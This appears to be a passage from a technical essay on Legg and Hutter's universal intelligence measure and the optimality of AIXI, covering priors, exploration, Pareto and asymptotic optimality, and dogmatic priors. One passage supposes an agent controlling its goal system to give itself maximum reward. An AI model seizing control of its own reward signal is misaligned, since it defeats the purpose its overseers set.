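The specialist's perfect result in C adds less than 0.001 to its score. But a broader agent doesn't always score higher. An agent with a perfect result in A and nothing elsewhere would score 0.25, while one with 0.3 in A and perfect results in both B and C would score about 0.20.

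*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises Υ because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's results in the simpler ones determine its score almost completely. The criticism holds when we compare one complex environment with one simple one. Together, though, the complex environments can count for more than it suggests, because the number of environments nearly doubles with each extra bit while the weight of each one halves.

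### A ladder of agents

Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, since it does well in only one environment, chess, whose rules take many bits to describe.

A simple learner ranks higher. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. It takes the action that has brought the most reward so far nine times out of ten, and acts at random otherwise. This is enough for it to exploit some regularity in a great many environments.

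The simple learner fails in a game that gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ whenever the player's action differs from the previous one. Its table doesn't record the previous action, so "up" and "down" look equally good. A learner that remembers the last two rounds can learn to alternate.

Both learners do badly in an environment modeled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom pays $2^{-k-4}$ in round $k$. Climbing pays nothing but lets the agent slide down in the next round, and sliding in round $k$ pays $2^{-k}$. Resting through the first two rounds earns about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. The learners usually rest because they consider only the next reward, while an agent that adds up the next two rewards climbs. More memory and foresight lead to higher scores, with AIXI at the top.

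The ladder shows that Υ ranks a program able to learn any simple game above Deep Blue, as a measure of general intelligence should. Legg and Hutter don't calculate any scores, but argue that each learner can adapt to everything the one below it can and more, so it should usually do better. Many other measures would give the same order, such as an unweighted average over a thousand simple games. The ladder therefore supports testing agents on many tasks, but not the particular weights in Υ.

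It also leaves out the comparisons people disagree about, such as whether a dog is more intelligent than a translation program. Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents scores higher.

Psychologists can check an IQ test against an independent measure, such as later success at school. Legg and Hutter point out that tests of animal intelligence have no obvious equivalent, since if success meant having many offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Researchers could at least check whether agents that score high on Υ also do well at tasks people care about. This would require approximate scores, and Legg and Hutter suggest getting them by generating random programs and using these as environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) began to investigate whether such a test could evaluate real agents.

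### Goals as rewards

An intelligence test for machines can't rely on explaining the task, because a machine may not understand language. Legg and Hutter use the dog trainer's solution of rewarding the right behaviour and letting the learner work out what earns the reward. In a narrow sense, every agent then has the same goal of earning reward, but the environment can reward anything from winning at chess to solving a puzzle. The drawback is that a low score may mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never discovered what the task was.

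A capable agent that wants something other than reward will also score badly. Legg and Hutter reply that if an agent pursues no goal, its intelligence is unobservable and has no practical consequences. This reply covers agents without goals, but not agents with different ones. A guest who loses at chess on purpose to please the host may be pursuing that goal very skilfully, but would score badly on a test that rewards wins.

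Wyeth and Hutter (2025) remove this restriction from AIXI in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They replace total reward with a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. The environment then doesn't need to send rewards, and the agent's goal could be, for example, to make surprising observations.

They require the utility function to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose a button gives utility only the first time the agent presses it, and gives $1 - 1/t$ if that first press is in round $t$. Waiting from round 10 to round 11 raises the utility from 0.9 to about 0.91, and waiting one more round always adds a little more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

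The change also requires deciding how to treat hypotheses that stop making predictions. Theorists have usually treated such a stop as the agent's death, after which it gets no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that one could instead treat it as ignorance and assume the worst rewards that the rules allow from then on. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the game first. Rewards in round $t$ are multiplied by $2^{-t}$. If the end is treated as death, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth 2/3. If it is treated as ignorance, the worst possible reward is 1, since the game has no reward of 0. By their definition, always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, so the riskier policy is better.

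Wyeth and Hutter have shown that the theory of AIXI doesn't depend on rewards. But each utility function has its own best agent, and their result doesn't provide a common score for agents with different goals. Υ provides a common score only by giving every agent the same goal.

### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter exclude uncomputable environments because most of them have no finite description and little structure to learn, and no computer could run them as tests. They still allow random environments if a program can calculate the probabilities.

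The physical world might not be computable, as critics of Solomonoff induction also point out. Legg and Hutter answer that one could then base a new version of Υ on a stronger model of computation. They add that even without one, a computable approximation of the world would be accurate in a huge range of situations. This answer works better for Υ than for the convergence theorems, which require the true process to be among the hypotheses. A measure of intelligence can be informative even if its environments don't include the world we live in.

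Legg and Hutter go too far when they say that any broader measure would seem to contradict the Church–Turing thesis. They argue that it would let us effectively measure an agent's performance on problems that no program can compute. But nobody can effectively measure Υ either, so a broader measure that is also incomputable would not contradict the thesis.

AIXI is not computable, so no environment in $E$ contains another AIXI. Υ therefore tests an agent only against computable opponents, never its strongest possible rival. Genewein and colleagues call this a shortcoming of the theory and report that Meulemans and colleagues addressed it in 2025 with a version in which agents can reason about other universal agents.

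Genewein and colleagues also raise the opposite worry, that the set of environments is too wide. An average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of an AI meant to be useful in ours. A specialised learning algorithm may do better than AIXI on particular benchmarks. One could count only tasks of present or future human interest, but they warn that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Giving those tasks less weight would avoid this problem. Either change would make the score more relevant to people but would give up Legg and Hutter's aim of a measure not centred on humans.

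### A limit on total reward

The limit of 1 on total reward replaces discounting. A constant discount factor limits how far ahead an agent looks, and Legg and Hutter object that some task will always require looking further. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They considered weighting the reward in round $i$ by $1/i^2$, which makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older. They settled on the limit because it is simpler and keeps the total finite without a discount.

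Critics objected that nothing in the universe guarantees such a limit on rewards. Legg and Hutter reply that rewards don't come directly from the universe. Pain, for example, is a person's internal response to touching something hot. A more accurate model would have an agent, an environment, and a goal system that interprets what happens and issues rewards within the limit. The agent must not control the goal system, or it could give itself the maximum reward, as a person might by taking drugs. Legg and Hutter include the goal system in the environment to keep the model simple.

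The reply is convincing, but the limit doesn't remove the choice between early and late rewards. In the Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will show heads. If the game pays a dollar for each correct guess forever, the total has no limit, so someone has to scale the payments down. If round $k$ pays at most $2^{-k}$, less than a thousandth of the possible reward remains after ten rounds. If it pays at most $1/(k(k+1))$, an eleventh remains, which gives a slow learner more time to catch up. $E$ contains both versions, so their weights help determine how much Υ favours patient agents. The reference machine sets those weights, which is how Legg and Hutter avoided including an adjustable discount in their definition.

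### Why simple environments count more

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider Occam's razor part of intelligence. As evidence, they point out that intelligence tests count only the simplest continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 as correct.

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or no?" If the player answers "yes", they get the note. If they answer "no", the questioner keeps it. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player has worked this out and says "yes" to the thirteenth note, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots them. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might have said "no" and survived. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence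 means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if it sometimes fails. The test should therefore reward the use of Occam's razor on average. In Υ, the game without a gun has more weight than the game with one because its description is shorter.

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A very complex environment is still easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

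Legg and Hutter also discuss the C-Test, in which José Hernández-Orallo graded letter puzzles by a computable kind of complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14. They report that the test gave intuitively reasonable results with people. This supports using complexity to grade puzzles, but it doesn't support giving simpler puzzles more credit. Examiners often award more marks for harder questions, whereas under Υ's weights the first puzzle would count 32 times as much as the second.

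### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems seem to rule out any general measure of learning ability. If all eight three-bit strings are equally likely, the third bit is 0 half the time whatever the first two are, so no method of predicting it from them can be right more than half the time on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a general version for learners that assign labels to objects. With ten possible labels and all labellings equally likely, every algorithm is wrong on nine out of ten unseen objects on average.

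Bruce Edmonds concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which Υ doesn't use. They are right, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) also argues that a preference for low complexity is enough for learning on data of low complexity. But their reply implies that the differences between agents' scores come from the weights. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2011) adapted Legg and Hutter's measure to machines with a fixed number of states and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version. He also showed that Υ is biased unless one restricts the choice of reference machine.

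No theorem of this kind can show that every computable agent scores well below AIXI, a possibility Legg and Hutter left open. AIXI's expected total reward is finite, so AIXI collects all but a tiny part of it within some fixed number of rounds. An agent that followed a finite table of AIXI's actions for every possible history up to that point would collect almost as much. Any finite table is computable, so this agent is too, though nobody knows how to fill in the table.

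### Two economists against Occam's razor

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, science suggests that simplicity and complexity coexist, as when particles combine into molecules and planets. They also find the word "simplicity" vague, and ask why scientists should choose a single hypothesis when they could offer predictions under every plausible one.

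The last two complaints don't apply to Υ, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once one has chosen a reference machine, and the universal prior keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. The first complaint remains, because Legg and Hutter show that people regard a preference for simplicity as intelligent, which doesn't tell us how often the simple answer is true.

Dominitz and Manski's main concern is missing data, which shows how the preference for simplicity can mislead. In July 2025, only about 67% of the households sampled for the US government's Current Population Survey responded. Suppose half of those who responded have some characteristic. If we know nothing about the rest, the true share could be anywhere from 33.5% to 66.5%. The simplest assumption is that the missing households resemble the others, which gives 50%. Interviewing more households at the same response rate would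 never test that assumption, so a prior that favours it would keep its influence however large the sample grew. The problem is less severe within Υ because each agent sees its reward after every round, feedback that real decision-makers often lack.

Dominitz and Manski also point out that averaging with subjective weights is only one way of making decisions under uncertainty. Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available option in any environment is smallest. In the toy example, the generalist ranks higher under maximin because its worst result is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the specialist. If these two agents are the only options, the specialist ranks higher under minimax regret because its shortfall is never more than 0.7, while the generalist's is 0.8 in C.

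Neither maximin nor minimax regret works well over all computable environments. One environment never gives any reward, so every agent's worst case is 0 and maximin ranks all agents equally. Others give the full reward for one particular first action and nothing for any other. An agent that always starts with the same action gets nothing in some of these, so its maximum regret is 1, the highest possible. A measure that covers so many environments needs some kind of weighting, though not necessarily $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

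Dominitz and Manski would consider a smaller range of possibilities. They see intelligence as the ability to draw up a realistic list of possibilities, one that neither assumes what nobody knows nor ignores credible information. Υ instead starts with every computable possibility and gives most of them very little weight. Their proposal fits how a careful researcher works, but it is far less exact than Υ, and they admit that it replaces one vague term, "intelligence", with another, "realistic".

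### Whether AIXI's top score is evidence

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is no coincidence that AIXI has the highest possible score on Υ. They derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents, the "intelligence order relation", which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* also calls Υ a variant of that ranking. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward in a weighted mixture of environments, and Υ measures the expected reward in such a mixture. AIXI must therefore have the highest score if both use the same environments, weights and treatment of future rewards.

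It is legitimate to define a standard and then describe the agent that meets it perfectly. The reasoning becomes circular only if one uses AIXI's score to show that AIXI is intelligent and also uses AIXI's top rank to show that Υ measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter come close to this when they give Υ's connection to AIXI as one of three reasons for accepting the formula. Another is the ladder of agents, which supports only the general idea of testing agents on many tasks. The case for the formula therefore depends mainly on the third reason, its derivation from what experts have said about intelligence.

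That derivation has some independent support. Binet wrote about adapting to circumstances long before AIXI, and Wechsler connected intelligence with purposeful action in 1958. But Hutter had introduced AIXI seven years before the survey appeared, so he and Legg already had a formula in mind when they decided which features of the definitions were essential. The emphasis on goals comes largely from their own field. Eight of the survey's seventeen AI researchers, not counting Legg and Hutter, use the word "goal". Only two of the 35 definitions from psychologists do, though several others mention an end, an objective or a purpose. None of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts does, while 16 of them mention learning, knowledge or understanding.

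Even if Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition of intelligence perfectly matched the definitions they surveyed, most of their formula would remain unsupported. An agent's average score over a thousand video games also measures its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as does the number of environments in which it reaches some minimum reward. Neither measure would necessarily rank AIXI first. AIXI's top rank depends on the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which Legg and Hutter took from Solomonoff's theory, not from the definitions they surveyed.

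## In what sense AIXI is optimal

The choice of weights matters more for AIXI than for Solomonoff induction. A predictor sees each new symbol whatever it predicted, so the data can correct unsuitable weights. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never get the data that would correct them. Some actions also have irreversible consequences. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, traces the difficulty of proving AIXI optimal to this change from a passive predictor to an active agent.

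Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. Suppose that going left leads to a reward of 1 in every round, and going right leads to 0. In a second environment, these rewards are swapped. After one round, the agent knows which environment it is in but can no longer change its rewards. A policy that starts by going left gets the maximum reward in the first environment and none in the second, while a policy that tosses a coin has an expected reward of 1/2 per round in each. No policy is best in both. In the matching prediction problem, where a sequence is either all ones or all zeros, a wrong first guess leads to only one error.

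Theorists have therefore proposed several weaker standards. Most of them use a policy's shortfall, which is the value of the best policy for the environment minus the policy's own value:

$$V^*_\mu(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, and both values count only rewards from now on.

| Standard | What it requires of a policy | Does AIXI meet it over all computable environments? |
|---|---|---|
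| Optimal in the true environment | No shortfall at any time | No, and no policy can |
| Pareto optimal | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Yes, but so does every policy |
| Balanced Pareto optimal | The highest weighted average value | Yes, if the weights are AIXI's own |
| Self-optimising | The shortfall tends to zero on every history, whoever chose the actions | No, and no policy can |
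| Strongly asymptotically optimal | The shortfall tends to zero on the policy's own history | No |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal | The average shortfall over all rounds so far tends to zero on the policy's own history | No |

An agent that knows its environment can meet the first standard, but the mirror-image environments rule this out for an agent that starts without that knowledge.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

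Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, its weighted average value would be higher than AIXI's, which is the highest possible.

Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. In the Two Coins Game, for example, always guessing 0 earns half as much as always guessing 1 if the coins are fair. But it earns more in an environment that ignores the coins, pays a dollar in every round if the first guess was 0, and otherwise never pays anything. So always guessing 1 isn't at least as good in every environment.

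The general proof builds such an environment for any defender and any challenger:

1. If the challenger does better than the defender in some environment, the two policies must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Take the earliest such history after which the challenger does better.
2. Build an environment that produces the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does.
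3. After that, let it pay 1 forever if the agent takes the defender's next action, and 0 forever if the agent does anything else.

Both policies collect the same rewards until their actions first differ, and from then on the defender gets all the reward. The environment is computable even if the policies aren't, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call it a "buddy environment". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extended the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

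AIXI's Pareto optimality is no evidence in its favour, because a policy of repeating one action forever is also Pareto optimal. Using a smaller class of environments wouldn't help much, since the proof of this needs only environments with a finite number of states.

Balanced Pareto optimality is more demanding. It requires that, compared with any other policy, a policy's weighted gains in some environments be at least as large as its weighted losses in others. This is the same as having the highest score on Υ, which AIXI has by construction. But the result depends entirely on the weights. With only the two mirror-image environments, the agent should go left if one has more weight and right if the other does. Leike and Hutter show that for any version of AIXI, there are universal weights that put 99.9% on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first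 action leads to reward 1 forever. On Υ with those weights, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

### The self-optimising theorem

Hutter's best argument for AIXI is another theorem from 2002. If a class of environments has any self-optimising policy, then the agent that maximises value in a mixture of that class is self-optimising too. The proof compares the agent with such a policy, $\pi$:

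$$w_\mu(h)\left(V^*_\mu - V^{\mathrm{mix}}_\mu\right) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\left(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi}_\nu\right)$$

Here $w_\nu(h)$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ after the history $h$, and $V^{\mathrm{mix}}_\mu$ is the agent's value in the true environment $\mu$. The left side is one term in the weighted average of the agent's shortfalls. The agent maximises weighted average value, so this average can't exceed the average for $\pi$, which is the right side. For example, if the true environment has a weight of 1/8 and the right side has fallen to 0.01, the agent's shortfall is at most 0.08. The right side tends to zero and the weight of the true environment does not, so the agent's shortfall tends to zero.

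In 2007 Legg and Hutter presented AIXI as succeeding wherever a general agent can. That is correct if "can" means that the class of environments has a self-optimising policy, but Leike and Hutter point out that the class of all computable environments has no such policy.

For example, suppose waiting gives a reward of 1/2 per round, and a button can be pressed once. In environment A, pressing it leads to a reward of 1 per round forever, and in environment B it leads to 0 forever. A history in which nobody has pressed the button fits A and B equally well. A policy that keeps waiting has a shortfall of 1/2 in A, and a policy that presses now has a shortfall of 1/2 in B. However long the history is, no policy can get its shortfall close to zero in both environments. The condition of the theorem fails, so the theorem guarantees nothing about AIXI in the class of all computable environments.

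Leike adds that the theorem has caused "great confusion" because Hutter's statement of it was not explicit about where the history comes from. If some explorer does well on the history it creates, the theorem implies that AIXI would do well on that history too, but not that AIXI would do well on the history it creates itself. Similarly, an agent that had read the notes of a critic who has eaten at every restaurant in town might choose dinner as well as the critic does, but without the notes it might never have tried another restaurant after the first decent one.

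### What AIXI does learn

AIXI does learn to predict the results of its own policy. If $\pi$ is the policy it follows, $\xi$ its mixture and $\mu$ the true environment, then with probability one

$$V^\pi_\xi(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h) \to 0$$

as the history grows. AIXI's estimate of the reward it will collect therefore approaches the true value. Theorists call this on-policy convergence. It follows from the convergence of Solomonoff induction, because once the policy is fixed, the agent's observations and rewards are just another sequence to predict.

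The result doesn't extend to actions the agent avoids. In the button example, suppose A has 10% of the weight and B has 90%. AIXI estimates that pressing is worth 0.1 and waiting is worth 0.5, so it waits. Its estimate for waiting is right, but pressing is actually worth 1 in A and 0 in B, and AIXI never finds out which. If the environment is A, it loses half the possible reward forever. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) also notes that Bayesian agents can fail even with a finite list of deterministic environments that all have positive weight.

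AIXI does better in more restricted settings. In a pure prediction task, each correct guess earns a reward, and no guess affects what comes next. AIXI succeeds at this task if it maximizes only the next reward, because it then chooses the most probable symbol, as in Solomonoff induction.

The other main positive result is for ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and "ergodic" means roughly that the agent can always get back to where it was. If the mixture contains only such environments and the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, its shortfall tends to zero. Leike explains that exploring such an environment to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of rounds. If that number is 1,000, exploration takes up a tenth of a plan for 10,000 rounds but only a thousandth of a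 plan for a million. With a constant discount of 0.95, the agent never looks further ahead, so the guarantee fails.

These results apply to a mixture of only the environments in that class. They don't imply that AIXI, which uses a mixture of all computable environments, succeeds in every ergodic environment on every reference machine.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Orseau refuted this in 2010. Leike's version of Orseau's argument doesn't require an irreversible action like pressing the button.

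In one example environment, the agent gets a reward of 1/2 in every round it stays. Exploring gives no reward for a long time and then returns the agent to where it was. Explorations that start later take longer, and one that starts in round $t$ takes up so much of the discounted future that the agent's value is at most $1/t$.

If AIXI kept exploring forever, then by on-policy convergence its estimate of its own value at the start of each exploration would tend to zero. But this environment is deterministic and fits all the data, so its weight never falls below its starting weight, say 1/1,000. AIXI could collect 1/2 per round there by staying, so it must estimate its best plan to be worth at least 1/2,000. Once its estimate for exploring drops below that, AIXI prefers to stay, so it must eventually stop exploring for good.

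A second environment is identical up to that round, but exploring afterwards yields a reward of 1 forever. AIXI has the same history in both environments, so it stays in this one too. Its shortfall is 1/2 in every later round, so its average shortfall tends to 1/2. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments, whatever the weights.

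AIXI makes no mistake by its own standard when it stops exploring. It estimates that exploring further would lose more reward than the knowledge would bring, and anyone who accepted its prior would have to agree. Orseau's result therefore counts only against the claim that AIXI is optimal regardless of the prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both non-trivial and objective, which seems right for the class of all computable environments.

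### An impossibility result and its limits

Other agents have a similar problem. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments.

The proof uses two environments with the same two actions, up and down. In the first, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives nothing. With a discount of 0.95, the next six rounds carry about 26% of the weight of all future reward, so choosing down six times in a row reduces the agent's value from 0.5 to at most 0.37. A strongly optimal policy must therefore stop doing this after some round. The second environment is the same until that round, but from then on the sixth down in a row, and every down after it, gives a reward of 1. The policy never discovers the change and gets at most 0.5, while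 going down from then on would be worth about 0.77.

They also showed that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. As in Putnam's argument about predictors, one can build a counterexample from the policy itself, here an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something the policy wouldn't do.

An uncomputable agent can be weakly optimal under a constant discount. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts as if the first environment on its list that fits the data were the true one, except during occasional bursts of random actions. It starts a burst in round $k$ with probability $1/k$, which gives an average of about 14 bursts in the first million rounds. It keeps starting bursts forever, and they gradually get longer, but they take up a shrinking share of its time.

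This result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the reward in round $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, and no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter add that their positive result also fails, while all the negative ones still hold, if Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward replaces discounting. That limit made Υ simpler, but it removes one of the few general guarantees available.

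Random choices make strong optimality possible. A deterministic agent that starts to explore has a large shortfall at that moment, but an agent that explores with a probability of 1/10,000 has a very small one. If the probability in round $t$ is $1/t$, it tends to zero and the agent still explores infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used random exploration to construct an "inquisitive" agent called Inq. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in, and it considers periods of exploration of every length. Its starting uncertainty is finite, so the total amount it can expect to learn is limited and the probability of exploring tends to zero. They proved that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided it doesn't look further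 and further ahead over time. Leike and Hutter's description of strong optimality as impossible is therefore out of date, though Inq, like AIXI, is not computable.

### Other ways to add exploration

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds exploration directly to AIXI. It calculates how much it could learn by exploring until its planning horizon. If that amount exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, it explores for the whole period. Otherwise, it acts like AIXI for one round. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

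Thompson sampling is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment in the class. They also showed that Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because the agent can keep returning to bad plans, though less and less often, and follow each one for several rounds.

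*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* describes an agent that relies on optimism instead of random choices and eventually acts optimally in any finite class of deterministic environments. In the button example, an optimistic agent would act as if A were true and press the button.

All these agents learn a model of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, the first agent with such a guarantee that does not learn one. For each available action, AIQI predicts how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of rounds if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. The prediction comes from a Bayesian mixture of many possible predictors. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally takes one at random. The true total for a round becomes known only many rounds later, so AIQI divides the rounds among several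 mixtures. Each mixture's rounds are far enough apart that the total for one is known before the next begins.

Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance, one can set up AIQI so that its shortfall eventually stays within that tolerance, with probability one. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of 0.95, their conditions require AIQI to predict about 150 rounds ahead and act at random at most once in 2,000 rounds on average. The guarantee also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture must include the correct probabilities for AIQI's own future rewards. These depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee avoid this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Unlike AIXI, AIQI can fail to be self-optimising even when a self-optimising policy exists, because it learns the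 value of the policy that produced its history, which may be a bad one.

### Optimal inside a trap

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with the best it could still do from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter concede that an agent that walked into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal, because every policy is equally bad there. They say this seems unavoidable for agents learning in environments where mistakes can be irreversible.

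Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try every trap, since any of them "might contain hidden treasure". In the button example, such an agent must eventually press the button in A. A and B look the same until it does, so it must also press the button in B. With 10% of the weight on A, Thompson sampling has a 10% chance of pressing at each draw, and after 50 draws it will almost certainly have pressed. In B it then gets nothing forever but has no shortfall. AIXI keeps its 1/2 per round in both environments, yet it is not asymptotically optimal.

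Exploration can sacrifice a lot of reward even without traps. Leike and colleagues describe a row of slot machines in which the first always pays slightly less than 1, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 others and the first machine pays 0.99. An agent like AIXI, with equal weights on the possibilities and a discount of 0.95, stays with the first machine and over 1,000 rounds earns 10 less than the best machine would have paid. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, and earns about 500 less. It does better eventually, but the guarantee puts no limit on how long that takes.

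The objection is weaker when agents can recover from their mistakes. Leike and colleagues prove that in such environments, with a suitable discount, Thompson sampling's average reward per round approaches that of the best policy. This guarantee is useful because it counts the rewards the agent lost while learning. But it excludes environments with irreversible mistakes, which are what make acting different from predicting.

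When mistakes are irreversible, an agent has to rely on its prior. AIXI presses the button only if its prior gives A more than half the weight. That weight comes from the reference machine, and waiting won't show whether it is right.

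## Starting assumptions that make AIXI behave badly

In the button example, which has only two environments, AIXI never presses the button because its prior puts 90% of the weight on the environment where pressing is a disaster. Leike and Hutter found almost no limit to the harm a prior can do even when it gives positive weight to every computable environment, as AIXI's definition requires. Their indifference prior leaves an agent with a finite lifetime no reason to prefer any action to any other. Their dogmatic prior can be built to make AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, because AIXI expects to lose all future reward if it does anything else.

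### Scrambling the agent's actions

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and acts for 20 rounds. Leike and Hutter build a reference machine that reads the first 20 bits of its program as a key. In each round where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. The rest of the program receives the resulting action and runs as it would on an ordinary machine. The machine is still universal, because a key of 20 zeros leaves every action unchanged.

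AIXI weights programs as if coin tosses had determined their bits, so all of the million or so keys have equal weight. Whatever the agent does, the rest of the program therefore receives a random series of actions. If going left leads to a reward and going right doesn't, half of the keys swap the two. Experience doesn't help the agent, because each round uses its own bit of the key, and earlier rounds reveal nothing about later bits. Every policy has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on its rule for breaking ties.

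The key has to be as long as the agent's life. If the same agent lived for 21 rounds, its last action would reach the program unscrambled, and its choice of that action would matter. Every program on this machine is longer than 20 bits, and Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural for that reason.

### Punishing disobedience

The dogmatic prior also works for agents that live forever. It relies on a universal mixture staying universal when one shrinks all its weights by the same factor and gives the freed weight to a chosen environment.

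Choose any computable policy π. Leike and Hutter add an environment ν that behaves exactly like an ordinary universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first action that π wouldn't take, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small number that one can choose freely. With ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005. Only their ratio affects AIXI's choices, and it is 100 to 1, so AIXI starts with about 99% of its belief in ν.

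As long as AIXI obeys, that 99% never changes and the ratio stays at 100 to 1, even after a million rounds, because ν and ξ give the same probability to everything an obedient agent can see.

Now suppose that obeying is worth 0.3 per round, and that the ordinary mixture promises the full reward of 1 for doing something else.

| | If ν is right (99%) | If ξ is right (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
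| Obey | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Disobey | 0 | 1 | 0.0099 |

Disobeying can never be worth as much as 0.01, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. Disobeying once would test the belief, because Bayes' rule would eliminate ν at once if anything followed other than the blank observation and zero reward that ν predicts. But to run the test, AIXI would have to give up an expected 0.3 for less than 0.01.

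A trainer could try to make AIXI stop following π by withholding rewards until obedience looks worthless, but this gets harder as ε shrinks. If ε is one in a billion, an occasional accidental reward may be enough to keep AIXI obedient. Leike and Hutter show that with a small enough ε, AIXI's expected reward gets arbitrarily close to that of π in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

### An agent that gets one bit in three right

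Leike and Hutter apply this to the simplest task for a universal predictor. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. A policy π that gets every third bit right and the others wrong earns an average reward of 1/3. Under the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, while someone tossing a coin would get half.

With a discount of 0.95, obeying π is worth between about 0.32 and 0.35, depending on how soon the next correct bit is due. Once AIXI has learned this, its estimate stays far above the threshold of 0.01. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the next reward as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Such an agent does better, because on two rounds out of three it expects almost no reward from obeying π and so has almost nothing to lose by disobeying.

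The same prior can keep AIXI playing a slot machine that pays out 2% of the time when the one beside it pays out 90% of the time. It can also make AIXI repeat any loop of actions forever, as long as the loop brings some reward.

Other Bayesian agents have the same problem. Leike later gave a version of the proof that pairs each environment with a copy that differs only in punishing disobedience. It applies to any Bayesian agent whose list includes environments with irreversible mistakes, as long as the weights can be chosen freely. The main exceptions are cases where the agent can always recover from its mistakes and looks further ahead as it gets older.

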